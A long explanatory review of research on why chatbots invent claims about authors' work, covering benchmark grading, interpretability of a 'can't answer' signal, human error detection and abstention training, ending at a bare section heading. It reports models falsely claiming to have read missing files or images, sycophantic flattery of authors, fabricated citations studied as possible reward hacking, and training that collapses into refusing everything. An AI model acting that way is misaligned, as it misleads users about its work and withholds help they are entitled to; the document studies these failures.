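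Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a dissertation title, guessing earns an average of 0.05 points and declining earns none, so guessing scores better however small the chance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while WildBench could give partial credit. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to prefer the version that guesses.

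Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

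The new version also includes an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that this cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would presumably welcome that change, but GPT-5 would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The researchers propose scoring rules that penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty.

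Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. This may also help explain the unreported retrieval failures in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

The argument shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of chatbots' guessing they cause. Naboulsi (2026) comes closer to testing this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which compares open models at successive stages of training. He put 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of three models. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. An answer counted as a failure if it cited a nonexistent work or cited a real one for something it does not support.

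On the questions about obscure works, the failure rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. But base models rarely cite anything. One did so in only 5.3% of its answers, so its low failure rate doesn't show that it was reliable.

Naboulsi's better evidence comes from changing the prompt but not the model. When he asked post-trained models for at least two academic citations, their failure rate rose from 34% to 74%. To check whether longer answers simply had more room for citations, he also asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The failure rate was then 28 percentage points lower than when he asked for citations, or 13 points lower in the analysis he had planned in advance. This fits what happened when Lin and Little asked ChatGPT for references and quotations.

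However, Naboulsi's main prediction failed. He reasoned that if training rewards fabrication, post-training should raise the failure rate most for obscure works, where declining to answer is most justified. The rate rose about as much for well-known works. He concludes that rewards may be the cause but that he has not proved it, because models trained to follow instructions might supply citations simply because someone asked for them. His models were also much smaller than the leading chatbots.

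### Can a model tell when it does not know?

The advice to abstain when uncertain only works if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models do this poorly. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to withhold.

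Researchers measure discrimination by how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models mostly scored between 70% and 85%, where chance is 50%. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that scored 71% and got a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A chatbot cautious enough to spare the historian a false account of her article would therefore also withhold many good summaries from other authors. For that reason, developers may prefer to let models guess even without pressure from benchmarks.

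*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects more broadly that OpenAI's explanation assumes models can represent facts and detect when they are missing, and that better incentives cannot supply this ability: "Incentives shape behavior, but they do not provide grounding." The theory does make this assumption, but the objection goes too far if it means that models have no such ability. Yona and colleagues found that models' confidence separates right from wrong answers better than chance, and researchers at Anthropic have traced some of the internal activity that leads a model to decline to answer.

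### The "can't answer" signal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a word that rhymes, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer. Because the full model is too complex to interpret directly, they traced these effects in a simplified copy and tested the results by changing the activity of the real model.

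The researchers first made up a name, Michael Batkin, and asked Claude which sport he plays. Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. Other features made the model more likely to name a sport, but their effect was weaker than that of the features for declining.

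Claude answered correctly about the basketball player Michael Jordan. His name activated known-entity features, which signal that the model recognises a name, and related "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features that would otherwise have stopped it from answering. So Claude appears to decline by default unless it recognises something that overrides this.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

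- When they strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features for Michael Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport. On some attempts it was chess.
- When they weakened the known-answer features for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes responded with words that suggested doubt, such as "Underspecified".
- When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name features for Michael Jordan, Claude did not decline, although their account suggested that it might.

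They next asked Claude to name one paper by a given researcher. For Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. For Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude replied that it could not confidently name a paper without checking.

Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the known-answer features that Michael Jordan's name activated. Batson's name activated no known-answer features. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features for Karpathy, Claude eventually declined to answer. When they activated the features for Batson, it invented an answer. Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and responded as if it also knew his papers. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper on his subject was a reasonable guess.

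Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. They had to change the features far more than the features vary in ordinary use, which suggests that they found only part of the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues found that such large changes can also cause errors just by disturbing the model. The account of the Karpathy error rests on one question put to one small model that is now two years old.

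Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's open Gemma models that distinguished names the models recognised from names they did not. By changing these features, the researchers could make a chat model decline questions about people or things it recognised and invent details about ones it did not. Lindsey and colleagues later confirmed the general finding in Claude and also identified a default "can't answer" signal.

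The Karpathy case can be consistent with the finding that models do better on well-known work, because Zhong and colleagues gave their models no way to decline. Claude could decline, and did so for the less famous researcher, but it invented an answer for the more famous one. If the account of Claude is right, a chatbot that can decline should do so for names it does not recognise, answer correctly about the people it knows best, and invent most about the people in between. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a chatbot invents claims across that whole range.

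Models may well have only partial information about many academics and writers. A historian's name might appear in dozens of conference programmes, course lists and acknowledgements that don't describe what she argued. That could be enough for a model to recognise her name, but not to summarise her work "The Empty Ledger".

### Similar scientists and easy questions

Recognising a name cannot fully explain why models invent claims, because some models confuse two people even when they have learned the relevant facts about both, and some answer questions about subjects they can have no information about.

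In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models distinguish between similar scientists. They wrote short biographies that each fitted two scientists almost equally well, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the person who matched the whole description. The researchers also asked the model separately about the facts that distinguished the two.

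Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. In many cases the model chose the wrong scientist in the comparison even though it correctly answered separate questions about the facts it needed.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often the training data links a person with an idea. In their example, a description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until a final detail rules out Einstein: the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein, because text about special relativity mentions him so often that the association outweighs the word "not". In their mathematical version, the odds of the wrong answer rise with the frequency of the misleading association, but this assumes that the description does not change which candidate the model finds more likely. That comes close to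 assuming the conclusion. Their experiment is better evidence that models confuse similar people than that fame causes the confusion.

The finding could still matter to authors who are less well known than a colleague. If the historian's rival is famous for arguing that churchwardens stole from the poor, a model might attribute that argument to the historian, even if it could state her own view correctly when asked about it alone. Adding her article to the training data would not be enough to fix that error.

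Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, instead asked models about things that do not exist. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 kinds of question, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in. One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, and an invented star, Bolo-03459, was placed in the constellation Scorpius. Since the models had almost certainly never seen these names, the only right response was to decline to answer.

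How often the models declined to answer depended on the kind of question. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, and for some relations a single calculation turns the subject's numbers into something close to the answer's. If the same calculation works for most landmarks and their countries, it will also produce a country for a landmark that does not exist. Lu and colleagues measured how well one such calculation worked for each relation. The better it worked, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining (correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across four models).

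For real subjects, the models answered more accurately on the same relations. Their wrong answers on these relations were also more likely to be of the right type, such as a real country but not the correct one. On other relations, they were more likely to invent a name that belongs to nobody. A structure that helps a model recall what it knows may therefore also make its guesses about unknown facts more convincing.

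Lu and colleagues stress that they found correlations and have not shown that the calculation is the cause. They worked mostly with small models, though the pattern also appeared in two larger ones. They did not test the relation between an article and its argument, which is probably too complicated for one calculation. A model might more readily invent the country where a historian works or the period she studies, but that is a guess from their results.

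These studies suggest that errors depend not only on whether the model recognises a name, but also on what the user asks and who else fits the description. Claude's mistake about Karpathy began with a name it recognised. But Lu and colleagues got invented answers even when they used names no model could have recognised, and in the other study, the model confused scientists with each other even when it knew about both.

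### When the author says "I wrote this"

An author who asks about her own work usually tells the chatbot that it is hers. Researchers have tested whether claiming authorship leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They kept each text the same but varied what the user said about it. The assistants commented more positively when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it than when the user denied writing it or said they disliked it.

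Developers can unintentionally strengthen this tendency. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. GPT-4o was also the model that told an essayist it had read an essay it could not open, but this does not show that flattery caused the false claim.

In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the assistants were always given the text, so they could exaggerate a poem's merits without inventing any of its content. A model that has only a title must make up what the work contains before it can praise it in any detail. Sycophancy could plausibly lead the model to do this, or it could affect only the tone, in which case the model would invent the same argument for someone other than the author but describe it less warmly.

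Flattery and invention may be linked. In the research on Claude, the "can't answer" features were active both when the model lacked information and when it questioned the premise of a user's request. An author who asks "What did you think of my article?" assumes that the model has read it, so if it hasn't, an honest reply has to correct her. Training that makes a model reluctant to contradict users might therefore also make it less likely to admit that it has not read something, though Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

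Models also claim to have read things when users aren't asking about their own work. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, users had not said they wrote the missing files, yet models regularly answered as if they had opened them. OpenAI reported a similar result with images in its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5. When it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its older o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A model can therefore pretend to have read something even when no author's vanity is involved. The drop between the two models suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem, at least for missing images.

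Training may encourage such claims if the people or programs that grade answers do not check them. Naboulsi built a simple grader that scored only the surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It rated the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Similarly, to a human grader who does not open the link in a user's message, a reply that discusses the article in detail looks more helpful than one in which the model admits it could not open the page.

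No published experiment seems to have tested whether addressing the author makes a model invent more. Sycophancy studies vary who wrote the text, but they give the model the text to read. Studies of invented references and unreadable files don't have the model address the author. Naboulsi came closest by changing one instruction and measuring fabrication, but that instruction asked for citations and did not concern authorship.

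His design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask a model about a few hundred real articles of varying obscurity, giving only the titles and changing only whether the user writes "my article", "a colleague's article" or "this article". They would need to count false claims about the contents separately from praise, which would probably increase anyway. They would also have to allow for the author's name, because a user who signs her message gives the model more to recognise. Based on the evidence from Claude, that might be enough to suppress the signal that it can't answer.

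## Why authors notice errors that other readers miss

The claims a model invents about an article usually fit the article's subject, so they can convince most readers, including experts. But the author can compare them with her memory of what she wrote.

### What each reader can check from memory

A layperson who reads the chatbot's reply about "The Empty Ledger" can judge only whether it makes sense and is consistent. Many people seem to rely on such signs. In a survey of chatbot users, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations themselves, and 58% of that group named poor content quality as the main sign. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense". The reply about the historian's article has no such faults, so a layperson would probably accept all of it.

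Another historian of poor relief, who would know more about the subject, might wonder about the paupers' letters, because most surviving letters of that kind date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and the article is about the years around 1600. But she would have little reason to doubt that the article argues that relief collapsed in the 1590s, since somebody could well have argued that. If she thinks the argument is wrong, she may conclude that the article is wrong rather than misdescribed. Unless she has read it, she can tell whether a claim is plausible for an article on this subject but not whether the article makes it.

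An author knows what she has and hasn't written. Josh Blackman could answer at once that he had not written for the *Charleston Law Review*. The colleague who asked him would have had to search for the article, and could not have been sure it didn't exist even if the search found nothing. Authors should also be better at noticing what a summary leaves out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A summary of the historian's article that didn't mention the missing payments would look complete to anyone who didn't know they were the point of the article.

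### A worked example

Suppose an account of an article contains three false claims. A stranger to the subject has a 5% chance of spotting each one, and the author has a 90% chance. Suppose also that the chances are independent, which means that spotting or missing one claim does not change the chance of spotting another. If p is the chance of spotting a single claim, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)³

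The stranger has a 0.95³ (about 0.86) chance of missing all three errors, and so catches at least one about 14% of the time. The author has a 0.1³ (0.001) chance of missing all three, and so catches at least one 99.9% of the time.

The table also includes an expert, who has a 30% chance of spotting each claim. All these rates are invented for illustration. In the last column, a reader spots either all three claims or none, so the chances are no longer independent.

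| Reader | Each claim | At least one, if independent | All three, if independent | At least one, if all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5% | 14% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Expert in the field | 30% | 66% | 3% | 30% |
| Author | 90% | 99.9% | 73% | 90% |

The assumption most likely to fail is that a reader's chance of catching one false claim is independent of whether they catch the others. The claims that relief collapsed and that parishes ran out of money come from the same wrong guess, and each makes the other more believable. Readers also differ in how carefully they read. If one stranger in 20 checks everything and the others check nothing, each false claim still has a 5% chance of discovery, but the chance that a stranger catches at least one falls from 14% to 5%. If the author skims one reply in ten, her chance of catching at least one could fall from 99.9% to 90%, making her a hundred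 times more likely to miss them all.

A reader who catches one false claim will probably look harder at the rest, which helps her find more errors but doesn't help a reader who never catches the first. A long fabrication is also easier to expose than a short one. With 20 false claims instead of three, even the stranger would catch at least one 64% of the time, assuming the chances of catching each claim are independent.

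Noticing one error is enough to make a reader distrust an account, but correcting the account requires finding every error, which the author in the table does only 73% of the time. The example also leaves out false alarms. A reader who doubted every sentence would catch every error, but their doubts wouldn't help anyone tell the errors from the accurate sentences.

### How well lay readers do

The stranger's 5% is a guess, but the rate measured in one online learning study is not much higher. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied an introductory statistics chatbot that they had programmed to make particular factual errors. The 177 learners could consult an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each answer. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an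 error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

A reader with a 15% chance of catching each error would catch at least one of three independent errors 39% of the time. People reading about an unfamiliar article would probably do worse. Some of the learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, and people who don't know the article have no knowledge of it that a false claim could contradict. The learners also had a textbook that contained the right answers, while these readers would first have to find the article. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors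 that involved logical fallacies but did not lead them to use other resources more. Shorter replies might not help readers much in detecting an invented thesis, since it need not contain a fallacy.

*When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* reported a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in which 77 primary school pupils heard a robot give right and wrong answers from ChatGPT to mathematics questions. Most pupils could tell which answers were right, and those who could solve the problems themselves were better at it. Readers can't check a claim about what a 2014 article argued in the same way, because they can't work out its argument by reasoning alone.

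The style of a text is also a poor warning sign. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news passages from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish machine-generated passages from human ones. People who described themselves as more familiar with fake news judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). These results need some caution because about 98% of the passages came from models and the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that each person judged at least five passages, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgements. The researchers also checked the AI passages for factual consistency, so the study measures whether people recognise AI writing, not whether they catch its errors.

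### How well experts do

A confident suggestion from a system they trust can easily mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the share that very experienced radiologists rated correctly still fell from 82% to 46%.

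Reading a mammogram requires judgement, so a radiologist may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion. Experts may be better at catching errors about whether something happened. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one error, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians would catch others.

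An older study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), is closer to the subject of attribution because it tested whether people could recognise a particular author's views. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, such as whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and collected four answers to each from the model. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

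The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to pick his answers out from the model's 80% of the time, but the 25 experts did so only 51% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers, told Vice that even people who knew Dennett's work well had substantial difficulty (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*).

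The experts knew Dennett's books but had not seen him write these answers, so they had to judge which one sounded most like him. A colleague of the historian would be in a similar position if a chatbot quoted a sentence from an article she had not read. An expert who chose the wrong answer in this study did not necessarily miss a false claim, because the model may have stated a view that Dennett did hold. Dennett did not take the test, but he would presumably have recognised answers he had just written. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of late 2026, which can probably imitate a well-known philosopher more closely.

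### Scientists who judged answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, judge a model's answers about their own papers. Each scientist chose three papers and wrote 12 questions about them. The system retrieved passages from the papers and passed them to Mixtral. The scientists said what they thought of the answers as they first read them, then went through them again with a checklist of 34 questions.

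| Type of error | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Scientists who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Inventing citation details, such as authors, titles or journals | 1 | 8 |

The scientists noticed without help when an answer misrepresented their work, but hardly any noticed invented citation details until the checklist prompted them to look. Only one had set out to check the citations, and another happened to notice a mistake in their own name. The researchers suggest that many did not know that models invent such details, and that checking them takes too long in a limited session. The 90% in the worked example may therefore be reasonable for a claim about an article's thesis but far too high for a page number.

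These figures are counts of scientists, not errors, so the share of errors each scientist caught cannot be calculated from them. Some of the errors could also be caught by someone who knew the field but had not written the paper. In one answer, the AI system stated that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The scientist objected that it works by diffraction alone, which any specialist in optics could have pointed out.

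An earlier phase of the project offers limited evidence of what authorship adds. Two of the study's researchers wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and they and a specialist in language models assessed the same answers. One question was about the testing of a set of microphones before its first real use. The specialist noted that the answer lacked crucial details. The paper's author knew that it had left out the main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the equipment. This is a single example that the researchers chose to publish, and the specialist was not an expert in acoustics. A proper comparison would give the same answers to the author and several colleagues in the field, and nobody seems to have done that.

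### An expert who missed a reference in his own paper

Maxim Topaz, an expert on both AI and healthcare, began his audit of biomedical references after an AI tool put a fake one into his own paper. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz routinely used such tools to polish grammar and formatting, and that the journal asked about the reference a few weeks after he submitted the paper. "I know about hallucinations," Topaz told Bove, and said he had felt deeply embarrassed. He told CBS News that he had been studying AI for 15 years.

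Topaz had written the manuscript, so he might have noticed an addition to his own reference list. But he had not written the cited work, which did not exist, and its title seemed plausible to him in a field with far more publications than anyone can read. If the reference named a real researcher, that person could have rejected it at a glance without knowing anything about AI.

He knew enough about AI to know that such errors happen, but he could not use that knowledge to identify the fake reference, and it may not even have made him more careful. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which people used ChatGPT for reasoning problems from a law school admission test. They did better than they would have alone but overestimated how well they had done, and AI literacy did not correct this.

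Bove also describes Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which had endorsements from prominent journalists and a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The *New York Times* found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations in it. Bove concludes that experts are no less likely than others to be fooled by such errors. These cases can't support that conclusion because they include no comparison with non-experts. The radiologists and the readers of Dennett also did better with experience. But the cases do show that expertise can't replace knowledge of the source.

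### Gell-Mann amnesia

An author who catches a chatbot inventing claims about her article may then ask it about a subject she doesn't know and believe the answer. The novelist Michael Crichton described this habit in newspaper readers in *Why Speculate?* (2002), a talk about the media. He called it the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. A reader finds an article on his own subject full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then reads the foreign news as if it were more reliable.

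Bloggers have since applied the idea to AI, among them Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*. But there is little evidence for the effect. Crichton had warned his audience that he would offer assertions without factual support, and no experiment seems to have tested whether people who catch a chatbot's error on their own subject trust it less on others. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) describe a related mistake in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They note that people see models compose poems and answer intricate questions, and wrongly assume that the same models won't fail at simple arithmetic. Like Crichton's reader, these people end up trusting the source too much, though they do so by generalising too much from a success rather than too little from a failure.

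Crichton preferred the courts' doctrine that a witness who is untruthful about one thing is untruthful about everything. The doctrine makes some sense for a witness who lies on purpose, since he may lie again on any subject. It would be a poor rule for chatbots, because their errors depend heavily on how well known the subject is, as the test on 9,108 papers showed. Most authors are little known, so an author who tests a chatbot on her own work is usually testing it where it is most likely to be wrong.

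The historian may learn little from such a test about a model's accuracy on other topics. Suppose a good model misdescribes 80% of obscure articles and gets 2% of questions on famous topics wrong, while a bad model misdescribes 95% and gets 20% wrong. She doesn't know which one she is using, so she gives each a 50% chance. If the model misdescribes her article, the probability that it is the bad one rises only to 54%, because the good one would probably have failed too. If the model gets a question on a famous topic wrong, the probability rises to 91%. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever even good models usually fail a test.

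She can reasonably infer more about requests like her own. If the chatbot answered from memory and invented her thesis, it will probably do the same for other little-cited articles in her field. If it praised the paupers' letters as confidently as it gave the article's correct title, its confident tone is not evidence that it is right, at least on questions of this kind. And if it implied that it had opened a link when it had not, she has good reason to check whether it opened the next one, even if the page is famous.

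An accurate answer can also mislead an author about how reliable a chatbot is. A celebrated novelist who asks about her best-known book is testing the chatbot where it is strongest, and its account of a beginner's first collection may be less accurate. An author could get a fairer picture by asking about several works she knows well that differ in fame, such as a standard textbook, a colleague's successful book and one of her own minor articles.

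### Where authors are poor judges

Authors forget what they wrote. Herb Lin had to look up committee hearings to be sure he had not testified at them, and all ten NASA scientists compared the system's answers with their papers instead of relying on memory alone. No study seems to have measured how accurately authors remember work from ten or twenty years ago. Authors' advantage over other experts presumably shrinks with time, and an author with hundreds of papers may be unsure whether she wrote a particular one.

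Authors also change their minds. A historian who no longer believes her old argument might reject a faithful summary of it, or accept a false one that matches what she thinks now. The evidence for this is slight. One of Dennett's answers for the study was in tension with his early work, and he wanted to add a sentence. So "that is not my view" and "that is not what I wrote" are different complaints, and only checking the text can settle the second.

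An author has a stake in how others see her work, so she may call a fair criticism a misreading. The broadcasters who graded AI answers had a stake too. No experiment has compared how authors judge favourable and unfavourable accounts that are equally accurate. When an answer missed the point of a question, several of the NASA scientists considered whether their own wording was to blame, and some revised their first judgement. But they were volunteers judging technical answers, and had less reason to be defensive than a novelist reading a chatbot's opinion of her book.

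Praise may instead make authors too lenient. The best evidence comes from the short-story writers, who gave top scores for analysis to summaries in which they had flagged unsupported interpretations. This suggests they were lenient towards readings that flattered their stories, but the study did not vary the praise. In the statistics course, learners who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors, so if praise increases authors' trust in a chatbot, it could also make them less likely to catch its mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving authors the same false claims in a warm reply and a neutral one.

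## Training models to admit they do not know a person's work

An author can correct a false account of her article only after a model has generated it, so it would be better for the model to reply that it doesn't know the article. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this. These methods can reduce wrong answers to short factual questions, but it is much less clear that they would stop a model from inventing an article's argument.

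### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

In the earliest and simplest method, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and note which ones it gets wrong. They then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples that pair the questions it got right with the correct answers and the others with "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a newer method, names R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty* as early work of this kind. A later variant gives the model several responses to each question and trains it to prefer "I don't know" when that is the best one.

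The labels are crude because, when a model gets a question right four times in ten, the label depends on which attempt the researchers recorded. The labels also describe what the model knew when it was tested, and further training can change that. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about minor rivers still has to do the same when asked about an article on poor relief.

Researchers now often use such examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), this preparation can help a model abstain more often when it should, if developers apply it carefully.

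### A penalty for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and ordinary grading rewards guessing, as explained earlier. Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. Each question comes with a confidence threshold, *t*, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

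average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when the instruction tells it to. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 50% sure what the historian argued would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average by guessing, and 0 by abstaining.

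| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two requirements. The instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise whether a model that abstains more often outscores one that guesses more often would depend on the hidden penalty, and neither could be called better overall. The rule should also apply to the popular benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

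The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. In the experiment with GPT-5 described earlier, the model got about 49% of questions right and 44% wrong when it answered normally, and 42% right and 14% wrong when it abstained after giving two conflicting answers. Per 100 questions, the normal version scores 49 points under ordinary grading and the abstaining version scores 42. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the scores become 5 and 28, and with a penalty of 3, they become −83 and 0. The abstaining version scores higher at any threshold above about 19%.

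Anthropic's factual tests subtract wrong answers from right ones, so a model improves its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold seems too low for statements about a real person's work, though the right one depends on the use. A student looking for things to read can tolerate more errors than a referee can.

### Rewarding abstention during training

The same idea works as a training reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and "I don't know" earns a value *r* between them. If the model has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than *r* only if *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. A model trained with *r* set to 0 should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure, and one trained with *r* set to 0.5 should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning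 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* tested several models and datasets and found that the abstention reward gave direct control over this trade-off. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Training can go wrong in a way that this arithmetic doesn't predict. A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *KARL* (2026) examines groups in which every response is either wrong or an abstention. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention scores about 1.73 after the adjustment and each wrong answer about −0.58, whether an abstention originally earned slightly more than a wrong answer or far more. Dividing by the standard deviation removes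 the effect of the gap's size, so the developer's choice of *r* makes no difference in such groups.

*KARL* found that groups of this kind, which contain no right answer, dominate what the model learns about abstaining. They are common for hard questions. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, about 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer, so nothing in those groups shows that answering sometimes succeeds. The model may then abstain more and more. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all get the same score, and the algorithm has no difference to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a related collapse that also disables the term meant to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. A model that always abstains would never misrepresent the historian's work, but it would also decline to discuss books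 it knows well, such as *Pride and Prejudice*.

One remedy is to set the reward for refusing separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, models that look things up before answering. It estimates the model's chance of success on a question and makes the reward for refusing roughly 1 minus that chance. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, refusing earns 0.7 and trying earns 0.3 on average. At 80%, those rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The method also sets a minimum for the estimate, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse hard questions too early, and cuts the reward for refusing if training starts to collapse.

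This approach matters to authors because many of their complaints begin with a failed search. But researchers need questions with known answers to estimate the chance of success, and the training rewards only the final answer. A search agent could learn to give up on a trivia question when its search finds nothing, but still guess what an essay says when the link is broken.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

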